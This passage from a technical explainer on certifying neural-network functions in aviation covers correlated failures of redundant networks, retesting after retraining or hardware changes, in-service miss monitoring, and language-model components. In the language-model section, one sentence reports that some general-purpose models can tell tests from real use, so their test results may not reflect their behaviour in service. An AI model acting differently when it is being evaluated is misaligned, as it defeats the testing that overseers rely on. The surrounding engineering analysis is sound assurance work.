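A correlation of only 0.01 halves the benefit. At 0.3, the second network misses about 31% of the vehicles that the first one misses.

One shared weakness is enough to produce a correlation of that size. Suppose both networks have the beacon fault described earlier, so each misses 40% of vehicles with their beacons off, which make up 1% of all vehicles, and 0.1% of the rest. Even if their misses are unrelated within each group, both networks will miss the same vehicle about 1 time in 625, whereas multiplying their average miss rates would give about 1 in 40,000. The correlation between their misses is 0.32, entirely because both are more likely to miss vehicles with their beacons off.

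Software engineers found this problem long before neural networks were common. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities, working separately, write 27 programs from one specification. The programs decided whether radar data justified launching an interceptor missile. Each program was right on more than 99% of a million random tests, and six never failed.

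At least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If their failures had been unrelated, this would have happened on only about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Student programs may not be typical of industrial ones, but the experiment shows that programs written by separate teams may not fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others.

Image networks show a similar pattern. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found that networks with different designs made very similar errors when classifying pictures, while networks' and people's errors overlapped little more than they would by chance. This suggests that an attentive pilot may be a better backup for the taxi camera than a second network. The result may not extend to taxiing at night, when a dark tug is hard for both the pilot and the network to see.

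Newer models also make correlated errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Language models are very different from vehicle detectors, and this figure can't be used as the correlation in the formula above. But it is another reason not to assume that two networks fail independently just because they come from different developers.

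### Choosing how to combine the outputs

The best way to combine two networks depends on what the system does. If two taxi-camera networks each miss the vehicle in 100 of 10,000 encounters, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both will miss it in about 31 encounters and exactly one will miss it in another 138.

| Rule | Warnings given | Disagreements shown as faults | Unannounced misses |
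|---|---|---|---|
| One network only | 9,900 | none | 100 |
| Warn only if both detect the vehicle, as in the sign classifier | 9,831 | 138 | 31 |
| Warn if either detects the vehicle | 9,969 | none | 31 |

For an advisory camera, warning when either network detects a vehicle prevents more misses than requiring both to agree, but it can double the number of false warnings. The developers must therefore test the combined system against the limit of 1 false warning per 10 flights. Requiring agreement makes more sense if a false detection could apply the brakes.

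### Whether a second network is enough for Level C

The aviation target for a major failure is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Suppose one vehicle enters the taxi camera's view per flight hour, and every vehicle that both networks miss counts as a major failure. A network working alone could miss only about 1 vehicle in 100,000. With two networks whose misses were unrelated, each could miss about 1 in 316, several hundred times as many as a network working alone. At a correlation of 0.3, each could miss about 1 in 30,000, only about three times as many.

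The developers also cannot save much testing by measuring the networks separately. To show directly that both networks miss the same vehicle at most 1 time in 10,000, they need about 30,000 encounters without a shared miss. They could instead collect vehicles that the first network missed and show that the second misses at most 1 in 100 of them. That takes 299 such vehicles, but if the first network misses 1 vehicle in 100, collecting them takes about 30,000 encounters.

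The developers of the Level C sign classifier therefore no longer have to trace requirements to individual weights, but they do have to show that two networks rarely fail together. This is still progress, because nobody knows how to trace requirements to weights and a large enough output test can measure shared failures. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft could record 30,000 encounters for such a test in two and a half days.

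A regulator may still refuse the argument. Dmitriev and colleagues assign each network Level D within a Level C system, and EASA's 2024 paper would not allow this if both networks belong to the same AI/ML constituent. If a regulator does allow it, the developers should present the measured rate of shared misses, including results for night and for vehicles with their beacons off. Different programming languages and simulators are reasons to expect a low rate, but they don't show that the rate is low.

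## When output evidence stops being enough

The taxi camera's test results cover one network on one computer, in a stated mix of conditions, as an aid to pilots who still look outside. If any of this changes after release, the results no longer describe the system in use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on robots and other machines that act physically, lists changes that can invalidate an approval without causing an obvious failure, such as retraining, a recalibrated sensor, new users and a wider operating domain. It recommends targeted tests after minor changes, and a new evaluation when a change affects core behaviour or exposure to hazards.

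### Same accuracy, different failures

Retraining, compression and new hardware can all change which vehicles the camera misses without changing the miss rate. Suppose the approved network and an updated one each miss 15 of the same 3,000 encounters, but share only 5 of those misses. The updated network then misses 10 vehicles that the approved one detected. If most of those are at one airport, the camera is now less reliable for crews there.

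This happens because a slight change in the weights or in rounding pushes some borderline scores above the warning threshold and others below it, and these shifts can cancel out in the average. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that random steps in retraining can also make two networks disagree, even if they learned from the same data.

Several teams have measured the effect. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained small chemistry classifiers on resampled versions of the same data. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, updated photo classifiers that also had to learn new categories. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites an earlier study of language models with weights rounded to save memory. Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026),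 in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, ran the same language-model file on a Mac and on a small robotics board and tested it with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Effect on individual outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining (Prastalo and Jablonka) | 1.3–4.2 points' difference | 8.0–21.8% of predictions changed |
| Update with new categories (Ricci and colleagues) | Error on the old categories fell from 25.6% to 22.3% | 6.1% of images went from right to wrong |
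| Rounded weights (*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*) | Less than 2% lower | 5–13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong |
| New hardware (Michelson and colleagues) | 69.3% on the Mac, 68.3% on the board | 11% of answers changed |

In the hardware experiment, 224 answers differed between the Mac and the board. Only the Mac was right on 79 of these questions and only the board on 59. On the rest, the two gave different wrong answers. Michelson and colleagues repeated 20 of the 224 questions three times on each machine, and every disagreement recurred, so the changes were not random. A vehicle detector's outputs might change much less if most of its scores are far from its threshold, but its developers would have to measure this.

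They can't rely on results from compressing another network either. In the same study, storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 lowered one model's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points and another's by 20. Special training methods reduce the number of changed outputs but don't eliminate them. Prastalo and Jablonka cut changes by 40–54% by averaging several networks trained on different samples of the data.

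### How much to retest

The old test recordings are still valid for a new version if nobody used them to choose or make the change. A team that moves the taxi camera's network to a new computer can therefore replay all 3,000 labelled encounters with little effort. If the outputs are identical, only the timing needs further checks. Different computers do sometimes produce identical outputs. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) describes earlier research that grouped combinations of hardware and software by whether their outputs matched byte for byte. If some outputs differ, the new version has to pass the whole test again, and an engineer should watch every encounter where the output changed.

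After retraining a network, developers need to repeat the full test on new encounters (for example, 473 with at most one miss), because they have usually studied the old misses. They should also repeat the stress tests and subgroup tests. *RADE* (2026), a framework for systems built on language models, recommends checking each update on a permanent regression set and on a fresh set from changed conditions. For the camera, the regression set would contain every encounter that an earlier version missed. Like other encounters chosen for their difficulty, these don't count towards the 473.

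Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, offers a way to save labels. The developers run both versions on unlabelled recordings and label only cases where the outputs differ. Where the outputs agree, both versions are right or both are wrong, so these cases contribute nothing to the difference in error rates:

change in error rate ≤ share of inputs on which the two versions differ

If the versions differ on 2 encounters in 1,000, the miss rate can't have risen by more than 0.2 percentage points. In Balachandran's experiments, updates that needed labels took a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling at random. 56% of the harmless updates needed no labels.

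The saving is smaller for the taxi camera. With 15 misses in 3,000 encounters, the developers can be 97.5% confident that the approved network misses at most about 0.82% of vehicles. To stay within the 1% limit, the update may therefore differ from it on at most about 0.18% of encounters. Showing this at 97.5% confidence, which gives 95% confidence in both bounds together, takes about 2,100 encounters with no differences. Testing the new version directly is simpler. The developers should also keep checking the miss rate against the 1% limit, because ten updates that each add 0.1 percentage points would raise it from 0.5% to 1.5%.

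It would help to know which cases an update will break. Prastalo and Jablonka trained one extra network and reviewed the 30% of predictions that looked least stable, catching 58–100% of the changes. For language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign that works everywhere.

Internal evidence could in principle replace some retesting. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) proposes calculating a region of weight values in which a required property provably holds, then keeping every update inside it. A region that contains only the original weights is always valid but allows no updates, so the method is useful only if developers can prove the property for a much larger region.

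### Noticing that misses have doubled

The network can also stay the same while its surroundings change. Suppose airports buy darker tugs, and the camera's misses rise from 5 per 1,000 encounters to the limit of 10. To detect this, the developers could count misses over 1,800 encounters and investigate if there are 15 or more. At the old rate, they would expect 9 misses and see 15 or more by chance about 4% of the time. At the new rate, they would expect 18 and see 15 or more about 79% of the time.

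The time this takes depends on fleet size and the number of misses recorded. The table assumes six flights a day per aircraft and two encounters per flight.

| Aircraft | Every miss recorded | 1 miss in 20 recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 days | about 8 years |
| 10 | 15 days | 300 days |
| 100 | 1.5 days | 30 days |

The right-hand column is probably closer to what happens if the developers rely on pilots' reports. When the camera misses a truck, its log looks the same as on an empty taxiway. If the pilots see the truck, they brake and carry on, and they have little reason to report an event without consequences. They can't report the misses that matter most, which are the vehicles they also overlooked.

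False warnings, in contrast, annoy pilots, who then complain. A team that responds only to complaints may raise the warning threshold, which reduces false warnings but increases misses. A shift in reporting habits can also completely hide a change in the miss rate. If misses double while the share that pilots report halves, the number of reports stays the same.

EASA's 2024 concept paper asks applicants to decide before release which data to record in service, and to set metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that show whether the design assumptions still hold. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study based on standards and expert interviews, found that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague. The camera's developers will therefore have to choose most of the numbers themselves.

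They could set a target of 5 misses per 1,000 encounters and a threshold of 15 misses in each period of 1,800 encounters. Software would find the encounters without a warning by comparing the camera's log with the position records of airport vehicles, and people would review only those. Over twelve periods, there is about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so reaching the threshold should start an investigation, not switch off every camera.

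The developers should also count misses separately for each airport. Suppose the camera misses 8% of vehicles at one new airport because many vehicles there have their beacons off. If that airport supplies 2% of all encounters, the fleet's average miss rate rises only from 0.5% to 0.65%. But there is about a 95% chance that the airport's first 60 encounters would include two or more misses, which would reveal the problem.

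### What to do when conditions change

Input statistics, such as brightness or the share of night pictures, can give an earlier sign because they need no labels. They show that conditions have changed, but not whether the camera misses more vehicles. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly warns that a large gap between a model's predictions and its sensor measurements could come from a new environment, a faulty sensor or an attack, and that a small gap doesn't prove safety.

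When only the mix of conditions has changed, the developers can reweight their old results. A camera that misses 0.2% of vehicles by day and 0.95% at night has an average miss rate of 0.5% when 40% of encounters are at night. If that share rises to 60%, the average becomes 0.65%, which is still within the limit. New types of vehicle need new test encounters because the old results don't cover them.

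A replacement camera also needs a test, even if it has the same resolution. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites research in which differences in image processing between devices changed a network's predictions. It adds that industrial equipment can stay in service for more than five years, so fleets often contain a mix of hardware. The developers can mount the old and new cameras side by side, record the same encounters with both and compare the warnings.

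Retraining is not always the right response. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) explains that teams usually have few recent labelled examples, don't know how conditions will change and struggle to compare the cost of retraining with that of poor performance. For the taxi camera, excluding one airport from the approved use for a few months may be safer than rushing out a new network.

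### When people or other systems start to depend on the output

Pilots and airlines may slowly come to rely more on the camera after release, so the simulator trial behind the original hazard assessment can become out of date. An early sign in flight records is a fall in how often pilots slow down before the warning sounds. If they usually do so, they are finding vehicles for themselves, but if the share of encounters falls from 80% to 30%, they may be waiting for the camera. Other signs are crews taxiing faster in poor visibility, or an airline delaying flights when the camera is broken.

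The airline can check whether pilots notice the vehicle without a warning by suppressing one warning per pilot during regular simulator training. If 59 pilots in a row notice it in time, the airline can be 95% confident that at least 95% of its pilots would. If several don't, testing the camera on more encounters won't help, because the Level D argument depended on pilots noticing the vehicle themselves. The developers can change the alert, restrict the camera to good visibility or accept a higher level.

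Connecting another system, such as an automatic taxi system, to the output can also raise the camera's level. Access controls on the camera's data connection can prevent unplanned connections. EASA wants assurance to match the degree of reliance as well as the safety risk, so a new use requires a new hazard assessment even if the network is highly accurate.

### Many copies, many components

A fault in the network affects every aircraft that meets the same conditions, whereas a cracked lens affects only one. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with 12,000 encounters a day, an update that doubles the miss rate from 0.5% to 1% adds 60 misses a day, or 840 if it takes two weeks to confirm the problem and withdraw the update. Releasing the update to ten aircraft first would limit the extra misses to about 8 over the same period. A staged release limits the harm while people investigate, although detecting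 a fault still takes just as many encounters. The developers also need to keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

Failures of low-criticality functions can also add up on a single aircraft. Suppose it has 50 Level D functions, each failing once in 1,000 flight hours. The crew would deal with a failure about every 20 hours. If the failures are unrelated, two would occur in the same hour about once in 800 hours.

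Failures that are minor on their own may be more serious in combination. Suppose losing both the taxi camera and a runway-sign reader in the same hour would be a major failure, with a target of about 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the two fail independently at 10⁻³ per hour, they fail together at 10⁻⁶, well within the target. If their failures have a correlation of only 0.01, the joint rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, slightly above the target. Testing the two functions separately would not reveal the correlation, and a joint test would take about 300,000 hours.

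Finding such links through process evidence takes less work. A list of each function's cameras, software libraries and pretrained weights shows what the functions share. If low sun can blind the one camera that feeds both functions, the designers should give them separate sensors or make sure the crew can manage when both functions fail.

### Language models as components

Developers can use a vehicle's position record to check whether the taxi camera did its one job correctly, but they may have no reliable test oracle for the answers of a language model that can do thousands of jobs. For example, an airport's safety notices can be summarised correctly in many ways, and a fluent summary may still omit a closed taxiway. The model's operational profile also changes whenever pilots ask a new kind of question. Some general-purpose models can distinguish tests from real use, so their test results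 may not reflect how they behave in service.

The drone benchmark shows how much a score can depend on the oracle. Michelson and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model gave a single letter, but the benchmark's own software searches the response for a letter. A very small compressed model scored 0% under the strict rule and 12.5% under the lenient one. The benchmark also has 200 questions for each of ten styles of reasoning, an even split that doesn't reflect how often a drone faces each kind of decision.

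Restricting the output makes testing much easier. The most accurate model in the study, H2O Lightning 4B, gives a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. It chose correctly 77.65% of the time, which is about 22 errors in 100, far above a limit of 1 in 100. Larger models may do better, but they need more computing hardware, which the drone has to carry.

Hardware can also change a model's outputs and speed. H2O Lightning got 80 of 100 questions right on both the Mac and the board, but one of its probabilities differed by 0.17 between them. A drone that acts only when a probability exceeds 0.5 could therefore act on one machine and not on the other. Another model took 0.5 seconds per answer on the Mac and 6.3 seconds on the board, long enough for an aircraft taxiing at 20 knots to travel 65 metres.

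Good results on one task may not carry over to another. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, tested small programs that direct a model to enlarge certain parts of a computer screen before it clicks. The programs improved accuracy by 10.4 to 17.7 points on one set of desktop tasks, but on another set they had no effect or reduced accuracy by up to 10.4 points. Switching to a larger model from the same provider did not detectably reverse any program's effect, which is mildly reassuring about model updates, though the team studied only two such switches.

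Aviation has no settled way to approve these models. EASA's proposed rules leave generative AI to a later extension, according to Unmanned Airspace. The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE covers only networks trained on labelled examples, which probably excludes most language models. Vidal Franco and Neophytides (2026) cover uses from air taxis to general-purpose models for satellite images in *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development*. They conclude that technical performance alone is not enough, and call for human oversight, a predictable fallback and tests under changed conditions.

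A developer can still make a reasonable case at Level D for a frozen language model that chooses from a short list, if the correct choice is known and the test questions match real use. The case is much weaker for free text. Balachandran's shortcut for retesting does not cover outputs that someone has to judge, so even a small update could mean reviewing everything again. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers and can replace it without notice, the developer can't be sure the tested model is the one in use.

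### Choosing a response

The table assumes that the original tests were sound and the original assurance level was right.

| Situation | Sign | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computer, same behaviour | Replayed recordings give identical outputs on time | Keep output evidence | File the comparison |
| Compression, or a new computer that changes some outputs | Some replayed encounters differ | Keep output evidence | Repeat the full test and review every change |
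| Retrained network | The weights have changed | Keep output evidence | Test on new encounters and repeat the stress tests |
| Familiar conditions in a new mix | Input statistics shift | Keep output evidence | Reweight the old results |
| New vehicles, airports or cameras | Purchase records or misses at one site | Add process evidence | Find what the data lacked, then test it |
| More misses with no visible pattern | The count crosses its threshold | Add internal evidence | Look for a cue, then confirm it with an output test |
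| Pilots depend on the warnings | Fewer pilots brake before the alert | Redesign | Change the alert or restrict its use |
| Another system acts on the output | A new data connection | Redesign | Block the connection or add an independent sensor |
| Several functions share a part | Losing them together would be a major failure | Redesign | Separate them |
| Language model with a fixed list of answers | Frozen version and a reliable oracle | Keep output evidence | Test each task separately |
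| Language model writing safety-related text that nobody checks | No reliable oracle | Refuse | Require an independent check or use conventional software |
| Supplier can replace the model without notice | No frozen version | Refuse | Require a fixed version |
| New role needs a failure rate too low to test | The hazard assessment gives a higher level | Refuse a case based on outputs alone | Return to the approved role or build a new case |
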